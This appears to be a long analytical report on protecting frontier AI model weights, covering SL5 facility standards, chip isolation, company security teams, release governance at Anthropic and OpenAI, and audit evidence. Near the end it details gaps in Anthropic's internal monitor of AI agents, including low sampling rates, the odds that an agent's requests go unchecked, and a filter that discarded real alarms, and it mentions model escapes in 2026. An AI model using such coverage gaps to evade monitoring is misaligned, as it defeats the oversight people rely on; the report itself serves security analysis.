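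Current chips don't fully provide this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the host's own processor, and manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. A hostile host might also combine operations that are harmless individually. For example, if one approved operation copies data within the accelerator and another exports results, a host might be able to export weights by running them in the wrong order. The chip could check the order of operations, or the company could merge them into larger units that it has verified as a whole. The draft lists the feasibility of both approaches as an open question.

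Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a chip's design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate now. This may be the hardest part of the timetable, because the developer doesn't control the manufacturer's plans. The post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* warns that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Five years from the draft's publication would be 2031.

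Some threats remain even if everything arrives on time. An attacker could hide harmful examples in the public data that a developer brings into the network for training. The draft requires the developer to hold such data in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also include misaligned models in their threat model, but leave measures specifically against these models to later versions of the draft. These measures look like the most urgent addition after the escapes of 2026.

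### Anthropic's two research projects

Anthropic has tested part of this design on a small scale. In February 2026 it listed seven possible "moonshot" security projects in its Roadmap. They included continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles, confidential computing throughout a model's development, and a system in which even researchers use models only through interfaces, without access to the raw weights. By 2 April it had chosen two projects: a mock research environment and a way to verify which model produced an output.

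In the mock environment, Anthropic planned to simulate isolated networks with a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase required only an inventory of the components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. By October, besides building its prototypes, Anthropic had examined the systems that would take longest to adapt to an isolated network and had begun putting controls from its inventory into production. The October entry in the update log gives no costs or timelines.

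Because the project put physical controls aside, its prototypes can't show whether researchers could work in windowless rooms without phones, or how long a company would need to build enough of those rooms. The SL5 Standard gives construction as one of the main reasons for starting early.

The other project produced the prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It runs on Anthropic's production systems, but the log doesn't include a description of the method. A simple version would rerun some of the prompts on a trusted copy of the weights and check whether that copy would plausibly produce the original outputs.

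Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it decided that mathematical proof was only one way to reach the goal. The check is meant to catch tampering that happens after training. It does not prevent theft, and it would not reveal harmful behaviour that an attacker introduced during training, because the trusted copy would behave the same way.

### Moving people to ordinary hardening

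In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the mock environment in favor of general hardening, which is the Roadmap goal "Leveling up across the board", due on 1 July 2027. This work is meant to protect the company's internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. Anthropic argues that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right.

Companies have good reasons to put hardening first. A state will use an old, unpatched flaw if one is available and save its secret ones for better-defended targets. Ordinary hardening also works against criminals and the company's own agents, and each improvement helps as soon as it is in place. Anthropic also suspected that powerful AI might arrive before isolated networks were feasible, in which case a model could be stolen before an SL5 facility opened to protect it.

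The decision makes less sense for work with long lead times. Anthropic can catch up on a prototype by adding engineers, but not on two lost years in a chip manufacturer's schedule. Choosing a site or negotiating over chip features also takes fewer people than hardening a whole company, so Anthropic could probably do both.

This matters more now that Anthropic is building its own data centres. The goals it added to the hardening project in October cover platform security as well as the buildings, because the company's "bare-metal deployments" are also increasing. On bare metal, a company runs its software directly on a server without a cloud provider's layer, so it must secure much of what the provider would otherwise handle, including the firmware that starts the machine and the settings that keep one workload from reaching another.

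A company that designs its own building can leave room for shielding, double-door entrances and separate cable routes, which costs much less than adding them later. It also takes on new duties, such as guarding the site, vetting the people who repair the machines and tracking every disk that leaves. The public wording of the goal doesn't tie the new work to SL5 or any other level on RAND's scale.

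### The case for government help

The Institute for Progress (IFP) essay on an SL5 sprint argues that companies will invest too little in security if left alone. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer loses nothing in peacetime, while its country bears the risk. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while society receives most of the benefit.

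IFP proposes that the White House coordinate a programme lasting two to three years. Several agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model whose developer discovers after training that it needs the strongest protection. Finally, the government would own full-scale facilities and operate them in partnership with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories. IFP expects this to cost tens of billions of dollars.

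The proposal would also help secure the companies' existing sites. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to test their defenses, using unknown flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI developers and share it with staff with security clearances. Agencies would also help companies screen employees, for which IFP cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

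Others ask for less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that companies seek advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially for SL5 and the upper end of SL4. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, suggested incentives for companies that reach a certain level, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

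Thiergart also warned against copying government methods unchanged. She informally estimated that a very high proportion of the developers' technical staff are not US citizens, including some who would be hard to replace, and she considered the clearance process too slow for the industry. She expected strict compartmentalisation to reduce productivity too much, and doubted that leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The SL5 Standard reflects this view by allowing remote offices and creating its own vetting system, but it leaves open whether that system is good enough.

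*AI Security Priorities* argues more firmly that companies cannot provide the isolated facilities and counterintelligence needed for SL5 on their own. This seems right for counterintelligence, since a company cannot lawfully watch a foreign intelligence service's agents. It is less clear for facilities, because private contractors already build rooms to government specifications and a company could pay for them itself.

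### Objections to SL5 and to state involvement

The government would spend tens of billions of dollars to protect the property of some of the world's most valuable companies. A subsidy may be fair if the public benefits from better security, but the government could instead require companies to pay as a condition of developing the most dangerous models. IFP proposes developing the tools first and deciding later whether to use them. This would postpone much of the expense, but not all of it, because a facility has to be built before anyone can choose to use it.

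Slower research may be a bigger obstacle than money. A researcher who can't run code interactively near the weights has to prepare each experiment, have the software tested and signed, and wait for results small enough to send over a very low-bandwidth connection. Estimates of the slowdown are still guesses. If only one developer works this way, a less secure rival may overtake it, leaving the most capable model less protected. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage within one country, but not between countries.

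Government help would also make developers more secretive. If government hackers tested a company's defences with classified tools, the results would probably be classified too, and the public would learn less about security than it does from today's redacted reports. Independent evaluators would find it harder to get in, because each of them would need the highest vetting or a permanent escort in a Red Zone. Anthropic has promised to embed such evaluators and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose a policy on their access.

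The most serious objection is that a government that owns the building, vets the staff and tests its security could take control of the models inside far more easily than it can today. RAND warns that developers have a much harder task if their own government is willing to act against them, and that warning applies especially here. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises a similar concern about letting the government veto model releases, since it could use the veto as leverage over a company for other purposes. Control of the only sufficiently secure data centre would give the government the same kind of leverage.

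Supporters of government-owned facilities can reply that a government could already use its legal powers against a company, and that leaving the models exposed could give a foreign state the same power. Both points are fair, but the government could help protect the models without owning the facilities. It could provide threat intelligence, help with vetting and supply equipment that companies can't normally buy, such as the NSA-certified encryption devices now available only to agencies and their contractors. This would fill the gaps that companies are least able to fill themselves and keep the weights in company-owned buildings.

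## Who does this work inside the companies, and who decides?

The companies' own staff do most of this work today. Outsiders know about these security organisations mainly from executives' biographies, job advertisements and published lists of controls, so any account of how they are structured is partly inference.

Anthropic has revealed the most about who does this work. Jason Clinton joined in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer (CISO), after more than a decade at Google. As deputy CISO, he guides detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT, according to a conference biography published by Databricks, a data software company. Anthropic's 2024 plans add insider risk, secure design and defence against advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time). The Stack, a technology news site, found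 open jobs at Anthropic in incident response, cloud security architecture, and container and virtual machine security.

| Function | What it does for the policy | Public evidence at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Decides who and what may request the weights, and removes permissions that people no longer need | Planned clearance levels and permissions for each role |
| Infrastructure and platform security | Reviews changes to servers, clusters and cloud settings; strengthens sandboxes | Planned reviews by the security team; job openings |
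| Detection and response | Watches the logs, investigates alerts and contains intruders | Clinton's biography; job openings |
| Insider risk | Trains staff, takes their reports and looks into suspicious behaviour | Planned insider-risk programme |
| Physical security | Protects buildings and searches them for intruders and listening devices | Clinton's biography; 2024 plans |
| Internal red team | Attacks the company's systems to find out whether the controls work | Mostly inferred; the 2024 plans name outside testers and a broad in-house team |
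| Governance and compliance | Turns the policy's wording into specific controls, tracks exceptions and collects evidence | Clinton's biography; planned Executive Risk Council |

Anthropic may combine several of these functions in one team or split one function across several teams. A single control usually needs more than one function. For two-party authorisation, for example, identity specialists write the rule, platform engineers build it into the storage system, analysts monitor how people use it, and a red team tries to get an approval under false pretences.

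Some functions also need several people to fill one role. OpenAI promises incident response at all hours. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five to six once holidays and illness are included. Keeping a second analyst on duty for the research clusters would double that.

Clinton's area includes IT, so the organisation that decides which programs may run on a laptop probably also manages the laptops. It has less direct control over the weights, because other departments run the training clusters, the servers that handle customer requests and the research tools. Security staff can write requirements for those systems but need other engineers to implement them.

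### Where the security chiefs report

Anthropic's CISO is Vitaly Gudanets, who previously led security at Netflix. Anthropic put its chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, in charge of security along with product engineering, compute, infrastructure, inference and data science, so Gudanets probably reports to him. Patil can order the infrastructure engineers to build what the security team needs. But he is also responsible for the systems that serve customers, so when a launch conflicts with a security control, he may settle the matter before the chief executive hears of it.

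Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, security issues could also reach the company's leaders through an Executive Risk Council, which those leaders would sponsor. The council would oversee the security programmes and periodically review whether they met the company's obligations. The plans gave it no stated power over releases.

OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir as CISO in 2024, while Matt Knight remained head of security, according to heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI*. In the spring of 2026, security began reporting to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and safety to its chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which cites The Information.

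Palazzolo (2026), who compiled an organisation chart of OpenAI in July, writes that Brockman reports to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and spends most of his time writing code. If both accounts are still accurate, OpenAI's security leaders are close to the top of the company, but their supervisor may have little time for them. A dispute between security and safety staff over an incident would have to go to Altman.

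### When security is late

Suppose a model is ready to ship but an important control on its weights won't be finished for another two months.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal role of the CISO in the decision | None stated | None stated |
| Who reviews the risk | Internal experts and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can delay the release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
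| Who can overrule them | The board; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve first | The board, which its Safety and Security Committee can alert |

The security team at each company is likely to know about the delay first, but its chief has no formal vote and has to persuade someone who does.

At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic created the post in its first policy, as Williams and Freund note, and in October 2024 gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Under Anthropic's current policy, the RSO approves relevant development and deployment decisions, decides how to interpret the policy, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, which matters for security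 because a contract with a cloud company can determine which other companies store the model weights on their premises.

The RSO and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Since both must approve, either can presumably block a decision. But the policy has no rule about who appoints or dismisses the RSO, so an RSO who opposes the chief executive has no formal protection against removal.

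Their discretion depends on the type of control. If the control is a goal on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the policy lets them release the model and explain the missed goal later. Anthropic has undertaken to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, but if its practice departs from what a Risk Report described, it may track the departure and report it afterwards. It should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. This expectation does not cover temporary changes, so a two-month gap might comply with the policy.

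Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so the decision may also fall between two reports. If a release is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The RSO's approval is then the main check written into the policy.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if the decision to proceed rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway. In the example, the executives could decide alone if they argued that the risk is low despite the missing control. If they argued instead that competitors' weights are just as exposed, the board and the Trust would have to agree.

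Requiring more scrutiny of the second argument makes sense, since almost any company can point to a careless rival. But the executives choose which argument to make, and they need approval for only one of them. The Trust can respond by requesting an outside review of the report. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment, and no rule requires the company to delay the release while they work.

The Trust is also very small, an independent body of four people according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Cuellar, one of the four, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. The Trust then began looking for a successor. An overseer who may later want to join the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, though nothing suggests that this affected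 Cuellar's work as a trustee. Anthropic could reduce the concern by requiring a waiting period before trustees can take jobs there.

### The same delay at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from across the company. Before a release, it receives a Safeguards Report that covers the security controls, how well they work and what risk remains. If a control is late, the SAG can request further tests, recommend a different kind of release, or find the safeguards insufficient. It should rarely first learn of a late control just before release, because the security controls for High models apply during development.

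Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only recommend. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the SAG, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The CISO has no reserved seat, and the group's recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

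A chief executive who overrules the SAG to release a High model would have to claim that its safeguards are sufficient, against the advice of the group whose job is to assess them. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, although it may redact or summarise it. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, which makes it harder for the company to overrule the group unnoticed.

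The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit corporation, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval and can halt the release of models. It also points out that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

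On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, whose Trust mostly receives information. But a board can stop a release only if it learns of the problem beforehand. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not commit OpenAI to notifying it before each launch. To use this route, the CISO needs direct contact with the committee, which neither of OpenAI's frameworks guarantees. The Frontier Governance Framework only includes the CISO among the officials who may propose changes to that document.

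The best real test of these arrangements came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work. Fortune calls this the first time OpenAI had interrupted parts of AI development over safety concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say who made the August decision about its Astra model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG recommended the pause, the security team asked for it, or Altman would have ordered it anyway.

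OpenAI's on-call staff have more direct power over a model in training, because under the August monitoring rules they should pause it themselves if they can't dismiss a serious alert. No comparable rule lets them hold a release.

### Google DeepMind and its parent company

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so it can rely on the security organisation that already defends Google's other products, including specialists whom a younger company would have to recruit. It also uses Google's data centres and chips, so it doesn't have to store its model weights with an outside cloud company. However, those specialists presumably have to divide their time between DeepMind's models and Google's search, email and cloud businesses.

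Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a Google model reached an early-warning level, bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. If a security control were late, such a council could withhold its approval, but it probably could not reassign Google's security engineers to finish the control. That would take a decision by Google's management, which could presumably also overrule the council.

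### Security teams and misuse teams

While the security team studies who is trying to get into the company's systems, other teams study what customers ask the models to do and stop them from misusing the models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, describes how Anthropic recruited analysts in July 2026 to keep Claude from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic published case studies from its Threat Intelligence team, which had spent eight months finding and disrupting attempts to use Claude for malicious activity.

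The same attacker may concern both the security team and the misuse team. If a criminal uses a stolen key to question Claude about explosives, the security team has to cancel the key and find out how he got it, while the misuse team has to read the conversations and judge how much he learned. Distillation looks like ordinary customer traffic but takes something the security team is supposed to protect. A hacking group that uses Claude to write malware may also be planning to attack Anthropic, so the network addresses and methods it reveals as a customer can help the company defend itself. In 2024, Anthropic planned to use additional threat intelligence to detect suspicious access to critical assets.

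However, the two sides can't share everything. Customers' conversations are confidential, and a security analyst tracing a stolen password seldom needs to read them. Details of how the company detects intruders are just as sensitive, because someone on the misuse team could be an insider threat.

Some jobs with "security" in the title involve neither task. Anthropic advertised for a former CISO, deputy CISO or equivalent, with at least ten years' experience, to discuss security with customers, support important sales, and work with the Trust & Safety, product and policy teams. The person in this job may pass on useful information about customers' fears, but does not protect the model weights. Counting a company's security vacancies therefore overstates how many people it is hiring to carry out its scaling policy.

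### The staff Anthropic moved in 2026

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was lending 150 product engineers to work focused primarily on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were about to follow, according to Mathur.

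These figures shouldn't be added, because some people may appear in both announcements and the November groups include alignment staff who have little to do with protecting weights. Neither announcement gives the previous size of the security organisation.

Product engineers are well suited to part of the work. They know the company's code, so they can retire old services, strengthen identity checks between internal systems and fix flaws. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and he considered this typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. With that many issues, the borrowed engineers had plenty of routine work, but the count is a poor measure of how much safer the company became, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

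Engineers on loan are less useful for tracing a skilled intruder or running an insider-risk programme, both of which take years of experience. They also take what they have learned with them when they return to product work. Every engineer who repairs a security system needs some access to it, so a rapid expansion adds people who could misuse that access. Anthropic has cut standing access to weights and customer data, which should limit this risk.

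Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with programs it writes itself, with Claude's help. This removes some of the suppliers through whom an attacker could get in, but Anthropic's own engineers will have to find and fix flaws in the new programs for as long as the company uses them, even after these transfers end.

### OpenAI's safety reorganisation

During the same months, OpenAI changed who advises on its thresholds. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, a new vice president responsible for research and safety.

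At the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, telling The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in different teams now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI.

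CTech reports that Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". According to The Next Web, one argument for the change is that colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, while a specialist who works beside the engineers can get a problem fixed. The Next Web's main objection is that no single team now sees all the risks together, and that the people who assess dangerous capabilities may belong to the teams shipping the product.

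For the security team, the most important judgement is whether a model has reached a cybersecurity threshold, because that triggers the stricter controls. A cyber specialist close to the training run may notice the signs early, giving security staff more time, but may also feel pressure to place the model just below the threshold. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical within about a week of the reported break-up, so the break-up did not prevent an inconvenient finding, though much of the testing may have happened before it.

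The SAG has become more important as a result. When an earlier head of Preparedness stepped down, OpenAI said it had brought "all governance" of safety under the group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The SAG is now the obvious place to combine the separate teams' assessments, but its members have other jobs, and the leadership can replace them every year.

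### Security against research speed

Security and research compete partly for staff. The best candidates for both jobs are often the same people, and an engineer who is rebuilding a sandbox is not improving the next model. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic took staff from its training teams.

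Amodei considers even the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run substantial, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A security chief who asks for two more months is asking the chief executive to give up a large part of a typical lead. The security chief has no formal vote and has to show that the danger justifies the delay, usually without a theft to cite as evidence.

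His position is stronger before training than just before release, because the company has not yet spent the computing time, promised customers a date or seen what the model can do. Anthropic's delay to January came before training. It also spared the company a harder decision later, when the model would have been finished but the controls would still have been incomplete.

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That would ease the competition for engineers, because a company could speed up a delayed security control by giving it more computing power instead of borrowing staff from research. It would also give more influence over how well the company is defended to the researchers who train those models and the executives who allocate computing power.

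## What counts as evidence that the safeguards are in place?

A security chief who asks for a delay needs evidence that a control is missing or weak, and an executive who refuses needs evidence that the existing controls are good enough. Customers and governments, who can't look inside the company, need evidence too. The table ranks six common kinds of evidence by how much each can show about whether the attacker named in the policy would fail.

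| Evidence, weakest first | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The company has decided on a rule | Whether anyone follows it |
| Control record, such as settings and logs | A control worked on particular occasions | Whether the record is complete |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has an orderly system for managing security risks | How strong the chosen controls are |
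| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor tested stated controls over a period, often three to twelve months | Attacks that go round those controls |
| Penetration test | Whether skilled testers found a way into agreed systems in a limited time | Slower or better-funded attackers |
| Red-team exercise against a named attacker | Whether a team with that attacker's resources reached its target | Routes the team didn't try |

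The order would change for a different question. For example, a SOC 2 report is better than a red-team exercise for checking whether departing employees lost their access promptly all year.

### Certificates, audits and simulated attacks

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Each company decides which systems to cover, assesses their risks and chooses its own controls, so two certified companies can have very different controls. A company must justify leaving out any of the standard's 93 reference controls. An outside body checks the company's documents and then its practice, returns every year, and reassesses the company every three years.

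A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management of AI systems. Anthropic is certified under it and lists the certificate among its independent validations. Neither standard requires the certifying body to find out whether an intruder could copy a model's weights.

SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. In a Type I report, an auditor judges whether controls were suitably designed as of one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, and lists each test and any failures. Readers learn more from a Type II report than from a certificate, but companies usually share it only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

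In a penetration test, specialists try to break into an agreed set of systems. Two testers working for two weeks would put in four person-weeks. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop ten experienced professionals working for several months. Over four months, that is about 170 person-weeks, more than forty times as much. If the testers find no way in, that is therefore mainly evidence that the safeguards would stop the lone hacker described in SL2.

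A red-team exercise can test the safeguards against an attacker named in the policy's threat model. To test ASL-3 safeguards against organised criminals, the company might give ten people four months, a budget and control of an ordinary employee's laptop. Their target could be a file of random numbers as large as the weights and under the same controls, so that the exercise doesn't endanger the real model. Banks in Britain and the European Union commission exercises based on intelligence about real attackers, under the CBEST and TIBER-EU schemes. Coercion is hard to test, however, because a red team can't threaten an engineer's relatives.

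A failed attempt at theft is much weaker evidence about the safeguards than a successful one, which proves that a route exists. Even if ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Anthropic has had one outside adversarial test, but it targeted the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, not the security of model weights. ai.rud.is reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, first took this as good news but changed his mind because it means the company was already relying on a monitor with worse flaws than the tester found.

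### Why can a company pass its audits and still lose the weights?

An auditor compares a company's practice with a list of controls, but neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies an attacker those controls must stop. Suppose an auditor confirms that every employee uses a hardware key, that managers review access each quarter, and that staff install critical updates within 30 days. A criminal group could still break in without any of these controls failing. It could exploit a flaw 12 days after the update is released, before an engineer has installed it, then take over her laptop while she is logged in and send requests from it.

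The audit may also cover the wrong systems. Customers mostly want assurance about their own data, so a company may commission an audit of the product they use and leave out the research clusters that hold unreleased models. SOC 2 also lets the company omit its cloud provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's own report. Neither report is likely to include a test of whether the controls would stop a theft ordered by the provider's executives, the attack that Habryka described.

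Some controls exist but cover very little. An auditor could truthfully record that Anthropic monitors its models' activity inside the company, but according to ai.rud.is, one of the two main monitors checks 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions of common coding agents and only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If that monitor picks requests independently, an agent making 100 requests in the second group has an 82 per cent chance that none of them are checked. A later stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. Thezvi notes that the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms.

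Audits also cover only a past period, so a report on the year to June leaves out a data centre that opened in July. This matters for a company adding computing capacity as fast as Anthropic. Because the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has little reason to insist on a harder test than the one the company requested.

### One claim from requirement to sign-off

Take the claim "weight access needs two approvals". Anthropic and OpenAI both describe controls of this kind, but the details here are invented. To support the claim, a company needs evidence at six points:

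1. **Requirement.** The security team settles what the words mean. "Two approvals" could mean the requester and one colleague, or two colleagues besides the requester. In this case it means the requester and one colleague, and the rule also applies to programs unless they have an exemption.
2. **Control.** Engineers configure the storage system to refuse a read without a current approval. The evidence is the setting, its history and the list of people who can change it.
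3. **Log sample.** The auditor takes a list of reads from the storage system and looks for the approval that belongs to each. An auditor who starts from the approvals instead will never find a read that had none.
4. **Test.** A tester tries to read a weight file without an approval, with an expired one, and with one from her own second account. Each attempt should fail and trigger an alert.
5. **Exception record.** For each exempt account, the company records who allowed the exemption, the reason, any substitute protection and the end date.
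6. **Sign-off.** The control's owner and the security chief confirm the claim, and executives approve the public version.

The log sample might contain these four reads:

| Read of the weights | Approval | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 09:12: engineer repairing a copy | Colleague, 09:05, valid for four hours | In order |
| 11 March, 22:40: engineer running a test | The same engineer's second account, 22:38 | One person acted twice |
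| 19 March, 03:10: backup program | None; exempt until 28 February | Exemption had expired |
| 27 March, 14:02: engineer on call | Colleague, 14:20 | Approval came after the read |

Three of the four reads break the rule, although a hurried reviewer might accept the explanation for each. They also show that the control doesn't always block what it should, so the auditor needs to recheck the settings.

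A small sample can easily miss such cases. If 8 of 400 reads in a quarter were improper and the auditor checks 25 at random, the auditor has a 59 per cent chance of missing all 8. Since the logs are digital, the auditor can have a program compare all 400 reads with the approvals.

The evidence loses detail as it is summarized for sign-off and publication. An analyst may see 400 reads in a log, while the security chief sees a summary of three violations and the public sees a single line. Outsiders can read Anthropic's description of the control it actually uses and know which executives approved the report containing it, but they can't see the log, the tests or the exceptions.

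### What Anthropic puts in a Risk Report

Anthropic gives its fullest public account of its safeguards in its Risk Reports. Under its current policy, these reports cover the threats Anthropic considers, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place, including how well they work. Anthropic then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

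Each report covers all public models and the most consequential internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 was current as of 15 July, the earliest date allowed.

Anthropic also has to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time, even short ones, and discuss how they affected the risk. This is probably the most useful rule for security, because Anthropic can't drop a control it has described without telling readers or breaking its policy.

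Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. For the August report, Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for misstatements, omissions and excessive redactions. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes. It wrote that the section it reviewed was candid and largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident when it could have described it in general terms.

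Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without revising the report. A Claude model's review of a report about Claude models is hardly independent, but staff could check its objections against the same records.

The policy's main reasons for redactions are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Before July 2026, all of these employees were entitled to the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and its need to compartmentalize information further. The change also means that fewer employees can spot errors in what the full report says about their own systems.

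### When outsiders have to check a report

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the automated research threshold, and the report's redactions prevent an outside reader from meaningfully judging its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not cross the threshold.

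A report can therefore leave out a great deal about weight security without triggering a compulsory review. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even when none is required, but it had not done so for the August report, as The Next Web and thezvi point out.

These reviewers have more independence than an ordinary auditor. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. The Trust must also approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Apart from confidential details, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

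Anthropic requires reviewers with experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but they may not be able to judge a network's defences. The policy lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers by subject. To review the security of model weights, it would need professionals who test companies' defences by trying to break in.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might find that a Risk Report was late or that the Trust missed a briefing. The check explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so a company that filed its reports on time would pass even if its bandwidth limit didn't work.

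Employees may know about a failure long before a reviewer does. At Anthropic, they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. At least one of the executives who receive reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if a report concerns that officer, a board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches and protect the person who reported them. Its contracts must not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

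The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unconfirmed ones. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The policy doesn't require it to publish the number of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether few problems arose or people were afraid to report them.

### Weight security in the August 2026 report

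Anthropic covers the security of its model weights in an appendix to the August report. According to a summary on ai.rud.is, the ASL-3 protections still apply and the same attackers remain out of scope.

The ten controls are limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-party approval, allowlisting, hardware keys, device authorisation, restrictions on where staff can store weights in the cloud, hourly logins for privileged accounts, network segmentation, central monitoring, and rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them, so for a reader with no other information, there is a 60 per cent chance that two-party approval has a redacted caveat.

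The number of sites is growing, and so is the incentive to steal weights. Anthropic also expects AI models to improve faster than its defences mature, so more of its attackers may become too sophisticated for it to stop reliably.

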